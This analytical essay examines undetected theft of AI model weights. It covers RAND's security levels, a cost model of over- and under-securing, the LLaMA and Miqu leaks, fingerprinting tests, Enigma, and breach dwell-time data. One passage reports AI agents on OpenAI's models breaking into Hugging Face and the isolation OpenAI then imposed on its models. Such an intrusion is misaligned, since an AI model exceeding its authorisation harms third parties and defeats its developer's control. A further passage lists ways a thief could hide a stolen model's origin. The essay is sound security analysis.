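# Undetected theft of AI model weights and how it biases judgments of how much security is enough

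## What is being protected, and what it means to protect it too much or too little

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a long series of arithmetic operations that use an enormous set of these numbers. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the output becomes useful. The weights are then stored in files, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep private. A thief who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the company.

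Protecting model weights costs money and slows work, which people inside the company notice, while a theft may go unnoticed. One argument about AI security is that a developer learning from experience will therefore learn a lot about the burdens of security but very little about the consequences of lacking it, and so will end up with too little. Whether this is right depends partly on what "too little" means.

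### Why a copy is worth having

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because so many other things go into them: processing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or roughly 750 words of text. Besides computing power, a thief needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its operations fit together, but RAND thinks an attacker might work this out from the structure of the weights. These are 2024 prices, but it is the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one that makes a stolen copy attractive.

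In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stolen weights with stolen research ideas. They point out that a better training method can serve a thief for several generations of models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", since the thief can run the model or train it further without doing any research. The thief also escapes the safeguards a company can apply when it serves a model from its own machines, such as watching for dangerous requests and blocking customers.

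Copying also leaves the original in place, so customers get the same service as before. SecurityWeek, covering RAND's report in June 2024, noted that a skilled attacker can enter, take the weights and leave without altering the file, so the owner may never know. The owner also can't make the weights secret again. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and its references concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks became known because the copies appeared in public, which a thief who plans to use a model has every reason to avoid.

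The size of the weights gives the defender one physical advantage. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which RAND expected would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

### Five levels of protection

How hard the files are to steal depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level to counter each class, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

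| Level | Attack it answers | Rough upper scale of the attack | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
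| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Outside production use, weights on a completely isolated network |

The hardware limit on outbound data at SL4 can work even after an attacker has got in. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only outbound connection carries one megabyte a second. The thief then needs about 23 days of uninterrupted transfer, during which someone may notice.

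RAND's claims get weaker toward the top of the scale. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding attacks, or most of them, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The non-profit SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements.

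The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any estimate of how much a given measure reduces the risk of theft is open to the same disagreement.

### Too much and too little

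RAND states that its security levels do not imply what security an organisation ought to have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise leave organisations to weigh an asset's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Deciding how much security is enough therefore requires a standard from outside the levels, usually a comparison of cost with expected harm.

Take a single security measure. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a successful theft without it, p₁ the chance with it, L the harm that a theft would do, and C the yearly cost of the measure, counting lost work as well as money. The measure then prevents an expected harm of

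(p₀ − p₁) × L

per year. A developer is *over-securing* when it pays for a measure whose cost C is greater than this amount. It is *under-securing* when it goes without a measure whose cost is smaller.

Whether a developer should buy a security measure depends partly on how much harm a theft would do. Suppose a new access system costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 2%. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, the system prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, and a developer that refuses to buy it is under-securing. If a theft would do $300 million of harm, it prevents only $12 million a year, and a developer that buys it is over-securing.

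A company with guards, vaults and background checks may still be protecting its model too little if the model is dangerous enough and one more cheap measure would help. By contrast, some developers have published their models' weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that securing particular copies of those weights no longer has any value, so even a modest sum spent on keeping them secret is too much.

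A company can also make both mistakes at once. RAND lists finding an extra, less secure copy among the ways to steal weights, and warns that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer might search every visitor to its data centre but have a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly configured server. The searches do little to lower the chance of theft, because a thief can steal the forgotten copy instead. Calculating p₁ for one measure therefore requires knowing which routes to theft all the other measures leave open.

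L also depends on whose harm is counted. A stolen model could do damage far beyond the company that trained it, and the company would not pay for most of that damage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda built on interviews and a workshop with industry, government and civil society, therefore calls for public investment in measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". Several contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. If L includes harm to everybody, as the full sense of under-securing requires, even a perfectly informed company will often under-secure when it looks only at its own accounts.

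That is a problem of incentives, whereas the argument from one-sided experience is about information. It applies whether a company counts only its own losses or cares about everyone's. Either kind of company would go wrong by misjudging p₀, p₁ or L, and would find C much easier to estimate.

### The costs that people notice

OpenAI's tightening of its security in 2025 gives some idea of what C is like for employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company introduced stricter controls on information and vetted staff more closely. The article drew on a Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to OpenAI. The effort reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained in part on ChatGPT's output.

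The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, described internal systems that stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, a rule meant to protect the weights. It also described "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they are specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had the same access. The arrangement caused friction, and Design & Reuse quotes one employee complaining that "you either had everything or nothing".

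The costs of security were larger in 2026. That July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In response, OpenAI locked down its training and testing environments. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

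News reports give figures for some of the delay and expense that added security causes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Some work on Astra, a model then unreleased, had to wait until staff could move it to a more secure environment. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill for the monitored model activity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

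OpenAI took these steps because of what its own models had done, and nobody had reported a theft of weights. The example is still relevant to weight security because many of the same measures would also obstruct a thief. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists isolation and network controls among the purposes of the pause, and isolating a research cluster is about as burdensome whether it is meant to stop a model or a thief.

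SL5 would burden developers even more. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each store of the most sensitive weights sits inside a single facility, and any transfer above a set bandwidth has to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. One workaround they suggest, but call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites once a day on physical drives. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Developers would also have to invest early, because secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan.

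Identifiable people soon feel much of the harm from excessive security, and most of them know its cause. A researcher waits for approval to run an experiment, a product manager postpones a launch, and the finance department sees a larger computing bill. Even among the experts RAND consulted, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Excessive security also has less visible effects, such as experiments that nobody bothers to propose.

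### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting too little security can now be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People in an organisation see what security costs them.
2. Often, nobody there sees a successful theft.
3. Organisations adjust to the losses they see.
4. Prevention that works leaves no sign of its value.
5. Therefore organisations drift toward under-securing.

Premises 1 and 2 together describe a *feedback asymmetry*, in which people notice one kind of error they make but mostly miss the opposite kind. Staff complain about a rule that is too strict until somebody relaxes it, but a rule that is too lax draws no complaints if the thief is discreet. Premise 2 need not always hold, only often, and it is most plausible for the most capable attackers. RAND warned that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how common and how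 feasible advanced attacks are.

Premise 3 is that, in organisations generally, budgets and rules mostly respond to trouble that managers have actually had. The argument relies heavily on this assumption. If a company instead ignored its own uneventful history and based its budget on the best available estimate of the risk, the asymmetry would do little harm.

Premise 4 means that developers can't solve the problem by learning from success. A developer might have three quiet years for three different reasons. In the first year, strong defences persuade a capable attacker not to try. In the second, no attacker is interested. In the third, an attacker steals everything and goes unnoticed. All three years look the same to the managers, so they can't learn from them that the defences mattered in the first.

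The word "drift" in the conclusion means that security can weaken without anyone deciding to be careless. A team gets an exception to a network rule before a deadline, a dozen more people join the access list, and a review that used to take a week takes a day. Each change has a benefit people notice and no visible harm, so the next one is easier to approve. Because the conclusion is about a trend, a developer with strict security today does not refute it. If the conclusion is right, we should see security tighten after detected incidents and loosen during the quiet periods between them.

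## How model weights can be stolen without anyone noticing

The argument depends on the claim that developers often don't notice when a theft succeeds. An *undetected compromise* is a successful intrusion or theft that the victim does not know about. A developer may not know about a theft even if a server recorded it. For example, nobody may have read the record of a huge transfer at three in the morning, or the engineer who read it may have mistaken the transfer for a backup. An organisation can learn from a theft only if the people who set its security rules and budget hear about it.

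Several other situations look similar from the outside but teach the developer different things.

| Situation | What the developer knows | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected compromise | Nothing | Nothing, since the period looks quiet |
| Known but undisclosed | Someone took the weights, and it has told nobody | Its defences failed |
| Known but unattributed | Someone took the weights, but not who | Its defences failed, though not against what class of attacker |
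| Attempted but blocked | Someone tried and failed | Someone is interested, and at least one defence worked |
| Suspected but unproven | There are signs of theft that could have other causes | It depends on which cause it accepts |

An outsider who sees no reports of theft can't tell whether a company has suffered none, has missed one or has kept one quiet. Only a missed theft supports the claim about one-sided experience, because a company that hides a theft from the public can still learn from it. Blocked attempts can also mislead a developer. If it stops forty amateurs in a year, it may conclude that its alarms work well, but that is little evidence that they would detect a state agency at the top of RAND's scale of attackers.

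A theft can also move from one row to another. A theft that nobody noticed in March may be discovered in November, and the developer can start learning from it then.

### How a victim finds out

Suppose a state copies a model's weights and runs them only on its own machines, for its own staff. The developer could find out in several ways, some much more likely than others.

An alarm inside the developer's network can go off while the thief is copying the weights, whatever the thief plans to do with them, so it could catch a state as well as a criminal. Monitoring software might flag an unfamiliar account reading the weights or an unusually large transfer out of the building. But SecurityWeek counted almost forty kinds of attack in RAND's report, and the alarm has to cover the one the thief uses. An employee whose job includes moving weights may do nothing that looks unusual. If nobody notices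 the copying as it happens, the developer's own systems can reveal it later only if someone keeps the records and searches them again.

Outsiders sometimes discover a theft before the developer does. A cloud provider may see odd traffic, or people investigating a different break-in may find the developer's files on the intruder's server. Such discoveries could also expose a theft by a state, especially one that reuses servers against several victims, but they depend on the state making a mistake while it moves the files. Once the weights are on an isolated government network, outsiders can observe little that would reveal the theft.

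A ransom demand is the simplest way for a victim to learn of a theft, since a criminal who wants money for silence has to disclose it. A state that wants to use the model has no reason to tell the victim or publish the weights, so publication would expose the theft only if someone leaked the state's copy.

A thief might also sell access to the stolen model, and the owner might then recognise it. The owner could detect a theft this way if a state passed the weights to a company with paying customers, but not if an agency used the model to sort intercepted messages, because no customer would see the model's answers.

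The remaining way to discover the theft is through a defector or a spy, who can reveal the copy however well the state guards its machines. But such a person may take decades to come forward, and an intelligence service that hears about the theft may not tell the developer, for fear of exposing its source. The developer also has to believe the story. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) describes an allegation about a different kind of copying, in which a former Mistral employee claimed that the company had secretly trained its latest model on the output of a DeepSeek model. An insider's claim like this can start an investigation, but it isn't proof on its own.

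### The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted both became known when the files appeared in public. In early 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers, whom it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link the following month on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. Copies spread by torrent, in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page for the project. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

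In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared on the same forum. Early testers found it surprisingly good, and The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Outsiders didn't know where it came from, and VentureBeat reported that some users guessed Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released an old Mistral model.

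Mensch added that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that a developer puts into a model to recognise it later. The watermark could help Mistral identify the file once it was public, but it could not help Mistral detect someone at the customer's office copying it.

If the people behind either leak had kept the files to themselves, Meta or Mistral probably would not have found out, because each company had deliberately handed out copies and could not monitor every computer that held one.

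Public leaks are therefore a poor guide to the number of unauthorised copies. Two leaks would suggest about twenty copies if one in ten people who take a copy publishes it, but only about two if nine in ten do. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it is probably lowest for state agencies.

### Recognising a model from its weights

When a suspicious model does turn up, the owner of another model can often use *model fingerprinting* to tell whether it was derived from theirs. Unlike a watermark, which has to be added, a fingerprint consists of characteristics the model already has.

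One method of testing whether one model was derived from another relies on the random numbers a model starts with before training. A language model contains many small units whose order is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change how the model behaves. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the order of the matches is random. If one model was derived from the other, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. The strength of this agreement is used to calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least that well by chance.

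*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied tests of this kind to 21 public models with the same architecture. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests found all 69. One of the related models still matched after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The paper also confirmed that Miqu descends from Llama 2, which Meta had published. This fits Mensch's account of Miqu's origins.

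*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists several ordinary changes that a thief could use to hide where a model came from while keeping most of its abilities, including further training, removing parts of the model and rearranging its units. Rearranging the units is enough to defeat the simple version of the test above. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version that first works out which units correspond. This version doesn't give an exact probability, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models using a different mathematical summary of their weights, and could distinguish models with a common base from models that only came from the same company's series.

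These tests all require the suspect model's weights. A state that keeps its copy private gives the owner nothing to compare.

Other researchers have tried to detect derived models without access to the suspect model's weights. *Stemma* (2026) requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The owner knows the order in which the original model saw its training texts. If a suspect model finds the later texts more predictable than the earlier ones, that is evidence that it was derived from the owner's model, since the order was shuffled and should be unrelated to how predictable another model finds each text. In a test on over 40 models adapted from public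 ones, the probability of so close a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

They also developed a test that needs only text written by the suspect model. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the owner is willing to retrain the last part of its own model several times for comparison, with the data in a different order each time. So a state that used stolen weights to write posts for fake social media accounts might reveal the theft. But somebody would have to suspect those posts first, and the same state could use the model to look for software flaws without publishing any text.

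### Why distillation is easier to see

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A distilled model counts as independent in Zhu and colleagues' tests because it started from its own random numbers. But the competitor normally has to collect the answers by sending questions to the original developer's service, which can log every question.

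NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of this sort of copying, saying they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It also lists the American models that it says several of the companies copied from. Some of the detail deserves caution, because the sources listed for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 first came out.

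The advisory tells developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one customer would normally produce. The agencies say each provider still saw only part of the activity, because the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and bought access through resellers that hide the customer's identity. The agencies recommend that American companies share their findings with each other.

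Distillation leaves a partial record in the developer's logs, but a thief who has the weights can query the model on its own machines, so the logs contain nothing about that use after the day of the theft. A developer could therefore know far more about distillation than about theft, and might conclude that distillation is the bigger problem only because it appears in the logs.

### The German navy and Enigma

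A theft can also cause serious, visible harm and still go undetected if the victim attributes the harm to something else, as the German navy repeatedly did during the Second World War. The navy sent orders to its submarines, the U-boats, in messages encrypted by a machine called Enigma. British codebreakers first broke the naval version in August 1941, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. Reading a message, like copying a file, does not change the original.

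That September Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, saw that Allied convoys were slipping past his patrols and asked whether the enemy could be reading his orders. According to the Naval Submarine League's digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, the Naval War Staff assured him that nobody had penetrated the cipher but agreed to investigate. Days later, a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands, and Dönitz told the staff that either the ciphers were compromised or there was a traitor.

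The investigators picked out four suspicious cases and looked for the most probable source of British knowledge in each:

- A British message had described U-boats on their way south with surprising accuracy. But the boats had sent radio messages near Spain, so the British could have located the transmitters by direction-finding, and one boat had sunk a tanker on the way.
- The ambush at the refuelling point involved only one submarine, which hardly looked like a trap.
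- The British had captured a German supply ship and a U-boat, but the radio crews had had time to destroy the most important code books.
- A British order about shipping routes seemed to reflect knowledge of German patrols, which aircraft reports and good staff work could explain.

The staff concluded in October that the cipher was safe. By then the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all 15 Allied convoys that month avoided the patrol lines.

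Each explanation was reasonable, but the mistake was to consider the cases one at a time. Suppose each case was twice as likely to happen if the British had broken the cipher as if they had not. Any one case would be weak evidence, but if the four were independent, all four together would be 2⁴, or 16, times as likely with a broken cipher. The real figure would be lower, because direction-finding might explain several cases at once. Even so, an investigator who dismisses each case after finding a plausible alternative never combines the evidence.

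Although the investigators had misdiagnosed the problem, the navy still gained some protection, mostly by luck. It was already planning a new U-boat cipher, and the investigators recommended giving fewer offices access to it. When the U-boats received a more complex Enigma machine in February 1942, the British could not read their messages again until December.

In early 1944 the Allies sank two German supply ships in the Indian Ocean within about a month. A U-boat captain who saw the second one go down reported that refuelling meetings had presumably been "systematically compromised". *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, an American naval history of the codebreaking, describes the German navy's next remedy, which was to send out emergency cipher settings within 48 hours. This would have helped if the Allies had captured a machine or a list of settings, but it did not stop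 the mathematical codebreaking they were actually using. A German investigation then apparently decided that direction-finding and analysis of radio traffic could have revealed the ships' positions.

American codebreakers, worried that they had revealed their work, reviewed the same evidence as the Germans would have seen it. U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings between September 1943 and March 1944. The codebreakers thought that even this pattern was too irregular to support a strong conclusion, because the Germans already believed that Allied patrols were nearly everywhere.

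Ratcliff writes that Allied commanders could act on a decrypted message only if they had a second source, such as direction-finding, to serve as a cover story. A state with stolen weights might not need a cover story. If its companies suddenly produced a much better model, the American developer could reasonably attribute it to distillation, hired researchers or good work.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, argues that the naval investigators used flawed methods and dismissed fairly obvious signs, blaming spies and above all Allied radar. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article in an NSA journal, thinks that by 1944 the Germans acted as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma but assumed that someone had betrayed or captured the settings. In August 1943 a German agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading orders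 to U-boats, but naval command left the question unresolved. Meyer adds that naval command apparently did not know that other German services had found evidence in captured Polish records that the Poles had read Enigma messages before the war. An AI developer that receives a warning may likewise fail to act on it, or strengthen the wrong defence, if different departments hold different pieces of the evidence.

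The Allies did better when the Germans were reading one of the Allied convoy ciphers. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* dates the Allies' first fears to February 1943 and their proof to May, and they changed the cipher in June. They had a great advantage because they were reading German messages and could look in them for information that must have come from Allied ones. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*, they also set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers.

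German confidence in Enigma lasted long after the war. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the navy's signals intelligence service, wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. According to Ratcliff, one of Bonatz's reasons was that the Allies would never have kept such a triumph secret. The British government admitted the codebreaking in 1974.

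## What breach data show about undetected intruders, and what they leave out

The British read German naval messages for years without the navy finding out, but one case can't show how common such failures are. Security companies have investigated many more. One of them, Google's Mandiant, publishes yearly figures on *dwell time*, the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. The figures cover many kinds of break-ins in more than 16 industries, and only 17% of the 2025 cases were in high tech, so they are only a rough guide to thefts of model weights. They also leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered.

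### How long the intruders stayed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning how long an intruder went unnoticed, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and for North Koreans who had used false identities to get jobs as remote IT workers. Several of those workers went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

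Some of the longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a *backdoor* (a program that lets an intruder return to a machine and control it remotely). Intrusions with BRICKSTORM lasted a mean of 393 days, so some of the intruders must have stayed for more than a year. A few very long cases can pull a mean upward, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians.

The BRICKSTORM backdoor is hard to find because intruders install it on routers and remote-access devices at the edge of the network. Most large organisations run software on their laptops and servers that records suspicious behaviour and raises an alarm, but it often can't run on these edge devices, which is why intruders choose them. The devices also have little storage, which leaves investigators with few traces to examine (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The backdoor often survives a restart and an ordinary clean-up.

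### Who noticed them

In 2025, victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024. Outside organisations, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. We can learn little about secret theft from the cases that attackers announced. Without those cases, victims found about 60% of the intrusions (52 out of 86) and learned of the other 40% from an outside organisation.

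Help Net Security reports that the median dwell time was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when someone outside told them. For 2024, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives a median of 26 days when another organisation told the victim and 5 days when the attacker did.

Outside organisations may be finding the intruders that the victim's own alarms missed. Those intruders are probably harder to find, so the data don't show that outside organisations are slow.

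### Ransomware and the long fall in dwell time

Mandiant's figures go back to 2011, when the median intruder had more than a year inside.

| Year of investigation | Median dwell time | Share that victims discovered themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 days | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 days | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

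Between 2017 and 2023, the median in the middle column fell from 101 days to 10, but the share of intrusions that victims found for themselves also fell, from 62% to 46%. The shorter median therefore doesn't show that defenders had nearly solved the problem.

*Ransomware*, software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, could produce both changes. These criminals have to reveal themselves to get paid, and they prefer to do so before someone removes them. Among the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers announced the intrusion themselves in 49% of ransomware cases and 5% of all others. The median dwell time in ransomware cases was 6 days.

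Mandiant also gives the spread of dwell times for 2024:

| Dwell time | All intrusions | Ransomware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 45.1% | 56.5% | 42.2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 17.6% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 23.9% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.9% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| More than 1 year | 7.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |

Ransomware only partly explains the short detection times. It accounted for 21% of the 2024 investigations, and the median for the other cases was between 8 and 30 days, probably about two weeks. Defenders also seem to have become faster at detecting intruders. In cases where victims found the intruder themselves, which exclude those revealed by a ransom note, the median fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2024. Part of that fall may still be due to attackers causing more disruption, which makes them easier to notice.

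A change in the mix of attackers can also raise the median. In 2025 ransomware fell to 13% of investigations, while espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. The median could therefore have risen even if defenders were as good at catching each kind of intruder as the year before.

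For a developer worried about spies, the bottom row of the table is more informative than the median. Even among detected intruders, about one in thirteen had been inside for more than a year.

### Which intrusions reach the data

Mandiant only sees organisations that hire it, and this can bias its figures in either direction. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may deal with the problem itself, so the quickest discoveries may be missing. A company with poor security may not notice anything that would make it call an investigator.

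Other security companies get different results from different clients. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares Mandiant's median of 11 days with medians of 7 days from Unit 42 (the investigators at Palo Alto Networks) and 2 days from Sophos. Sophos's figure combines clients that called for help after a break-in with clients that pay it to watch their networks all the time. In cases without ransomware, the median was 11.5 days for the clients that called for help and 1 day for those under constant watch.

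Constant monitoring probably catches intruders sooner. But it also picks up minor incidents that nobody would have hired an investigator for, and these bring the median down too. The gap between 11.5 days and 1 day therefore doesn't measure how much the monitoring helped.

All three companies can count only the intrusions that somebody discovered, so the 52% of cases that Mandiant's clients found themselves is not the chance that a victim will notice an intruder. Suppose investigators know of 1,000 intrusions, of which victims found 520. Nobody knows how many more remain undiscovered, but if there are another 1,000, victims have noticed 520 out of 2,000, or 26%.

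### A hundred intrusions

An invented example shows how much a survey might miss. Suppose 100 intrusions begin on the same day. Sixty are noisy, and their victims discover half of them within 10 days and nearly all within a few months. The other 40 are quiet, and each has a 20% chance of being discovered within a year.

At the end of the year, the victims know about 68 intrusions, including all 60 noisy ones and 8 of the quiet ones. The median dwell time of those 68 is about 12 days. The other 32 intruders are still inside or have left with what they wanted, and no survey includes them. Statisticians call this *truncation*, meaning that a case enters the data only if a certain event, here discovery, has happened by the time someone collects the data.

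The median of 12 days correctly describes the 68 known cases. If a researcher could see all 100, the median time to discovery would be about 25 days. The researcher would still learn almost nothing about the quiet intrusions from that median, because nearly all of the 50 intrusions that victims discover within 25 days are noisy.

The *detection probability*, d, is a more useful number for judging security. It is the chance that a successful theft is discovered within a stated period. Suppose all 100 intruders stole something, and that discovering an intruder always reveals the theft. Then d over one year is 68% for the whole group but 20% for the quiet intruders. A state that wants to use stolen model weights in secret would try to be one of the quiet intruders.

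The median can even get worse as detection gets better. This table repeats the example with different chances of discovering a quiet intrusion, assuming that the chance stays the same from day to day:

| Chance of discovering a quiet intrusion within a year | Known after a year | Median dwell time of known cases | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 10 days | 40 |
| 20% | 68 | 12 days | 32 |
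| 50% | 80 | 15 days | 20 |

Median dwell time is lowest when victims never find the quiet intruders. If they start to find half of them, the median rises from 10 days to 15, and a manager who uses dwell time as a target would think security had worsened. A rise like Mandiant's, from 11 days to 14, could in principle occur because intruders are hiding better or because investigators are uncovering more old intrusions.

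Unlike the example, Mandiant's survey groups cases by the year in which Mandiant investigated them, so a spy who broke in during 2023 and was caught in 2025 appears in the 2025 figures. If the number of quiet intrusions stayed constant from year to year, late discoveries of older intrusions would make up for recent ones not yet discovered, and the figures would omit only the intrusions that nobody ever finds.

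If quiet intrusions are becoming more common, though, late discoveries of old intrusions don't offset the newer ones that are still undetected. Suppose spies start 10 intrusions in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and every victim takes two years to notice. The 2025 figures will include 10 of these intrusions and miss the other 60.

### When the records run out

Discovering an intruder doesn't always reveal when the intrusion began or what the intruder took. Investigators reconstruct this mostly from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and file transfers. Logs take up space, and organisations commonly delete them after 90 days.

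Suppose a company discovers a BRICKSTORM intruder 393 days after the break-in, the average for such cases, and has kept 90 days of logs. The logs begin around day 303, so they don't cover the break-in or about ten months of what followed. If investigators dated the intrusion from the earliest log entry, they would record a dwell time of 90 days instead of 393. They can look for other evidence, such as the dates on files, but Mandiant finds that skilled intruders alter those dates and delete logs.

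Gaps like this are common. In 2024, Mandiant could not determine how the intruder got in for 34% of intrusions, which it takes as a sign that many organisations keep poor logs or have weak detection. It found evidence of data theft in 37% of its investigations. Some of the other 63% may also have involved theft, with the evidence disappearing before anyone looked for it.

An AI developer could therefore discover an intruder and still not know whether its weights had been stolen. Mandiant warns that organisations without proof of what was taken may have to assume the worst and disclose it. The developer would then at least take a possible theft into account, though it might draw the wrong lesson if nothing was stolen. If it instead took the lack of evidence to mean that nothing was stolen, it would know about the intrusion but could miss the theft of its most valuable files.

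This is also a reason to be careful with d. A company that is good at discovering intruders may still be bad at discovering thefts. If it finds half of all intruders within a year, but has good enough records to recognise a theft in only 60% of those cases, then d is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

### Tests in which somebody knows the truth

Surveys can't count undiscovered intrusions, but a *red team*, a group authorised to attack an organisation's systems, knows when it has attacked and can see whether the defenders notice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a red team that tests other parts of the federal government, and it has published an unusually detailed account of one exercise in its SILENTSHIELD series.

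The exercise began in early 2023 at a large civilian agency, which CISA doesn't name, and lasted about eight months. For the first five months, the team imitated a foreign state's hackers without warning the agency's defenders, trying to take control of the network and find routes into other organisations. For the remaining three, it worked openly with the agency's staff to help them get better at detecting such an attack.

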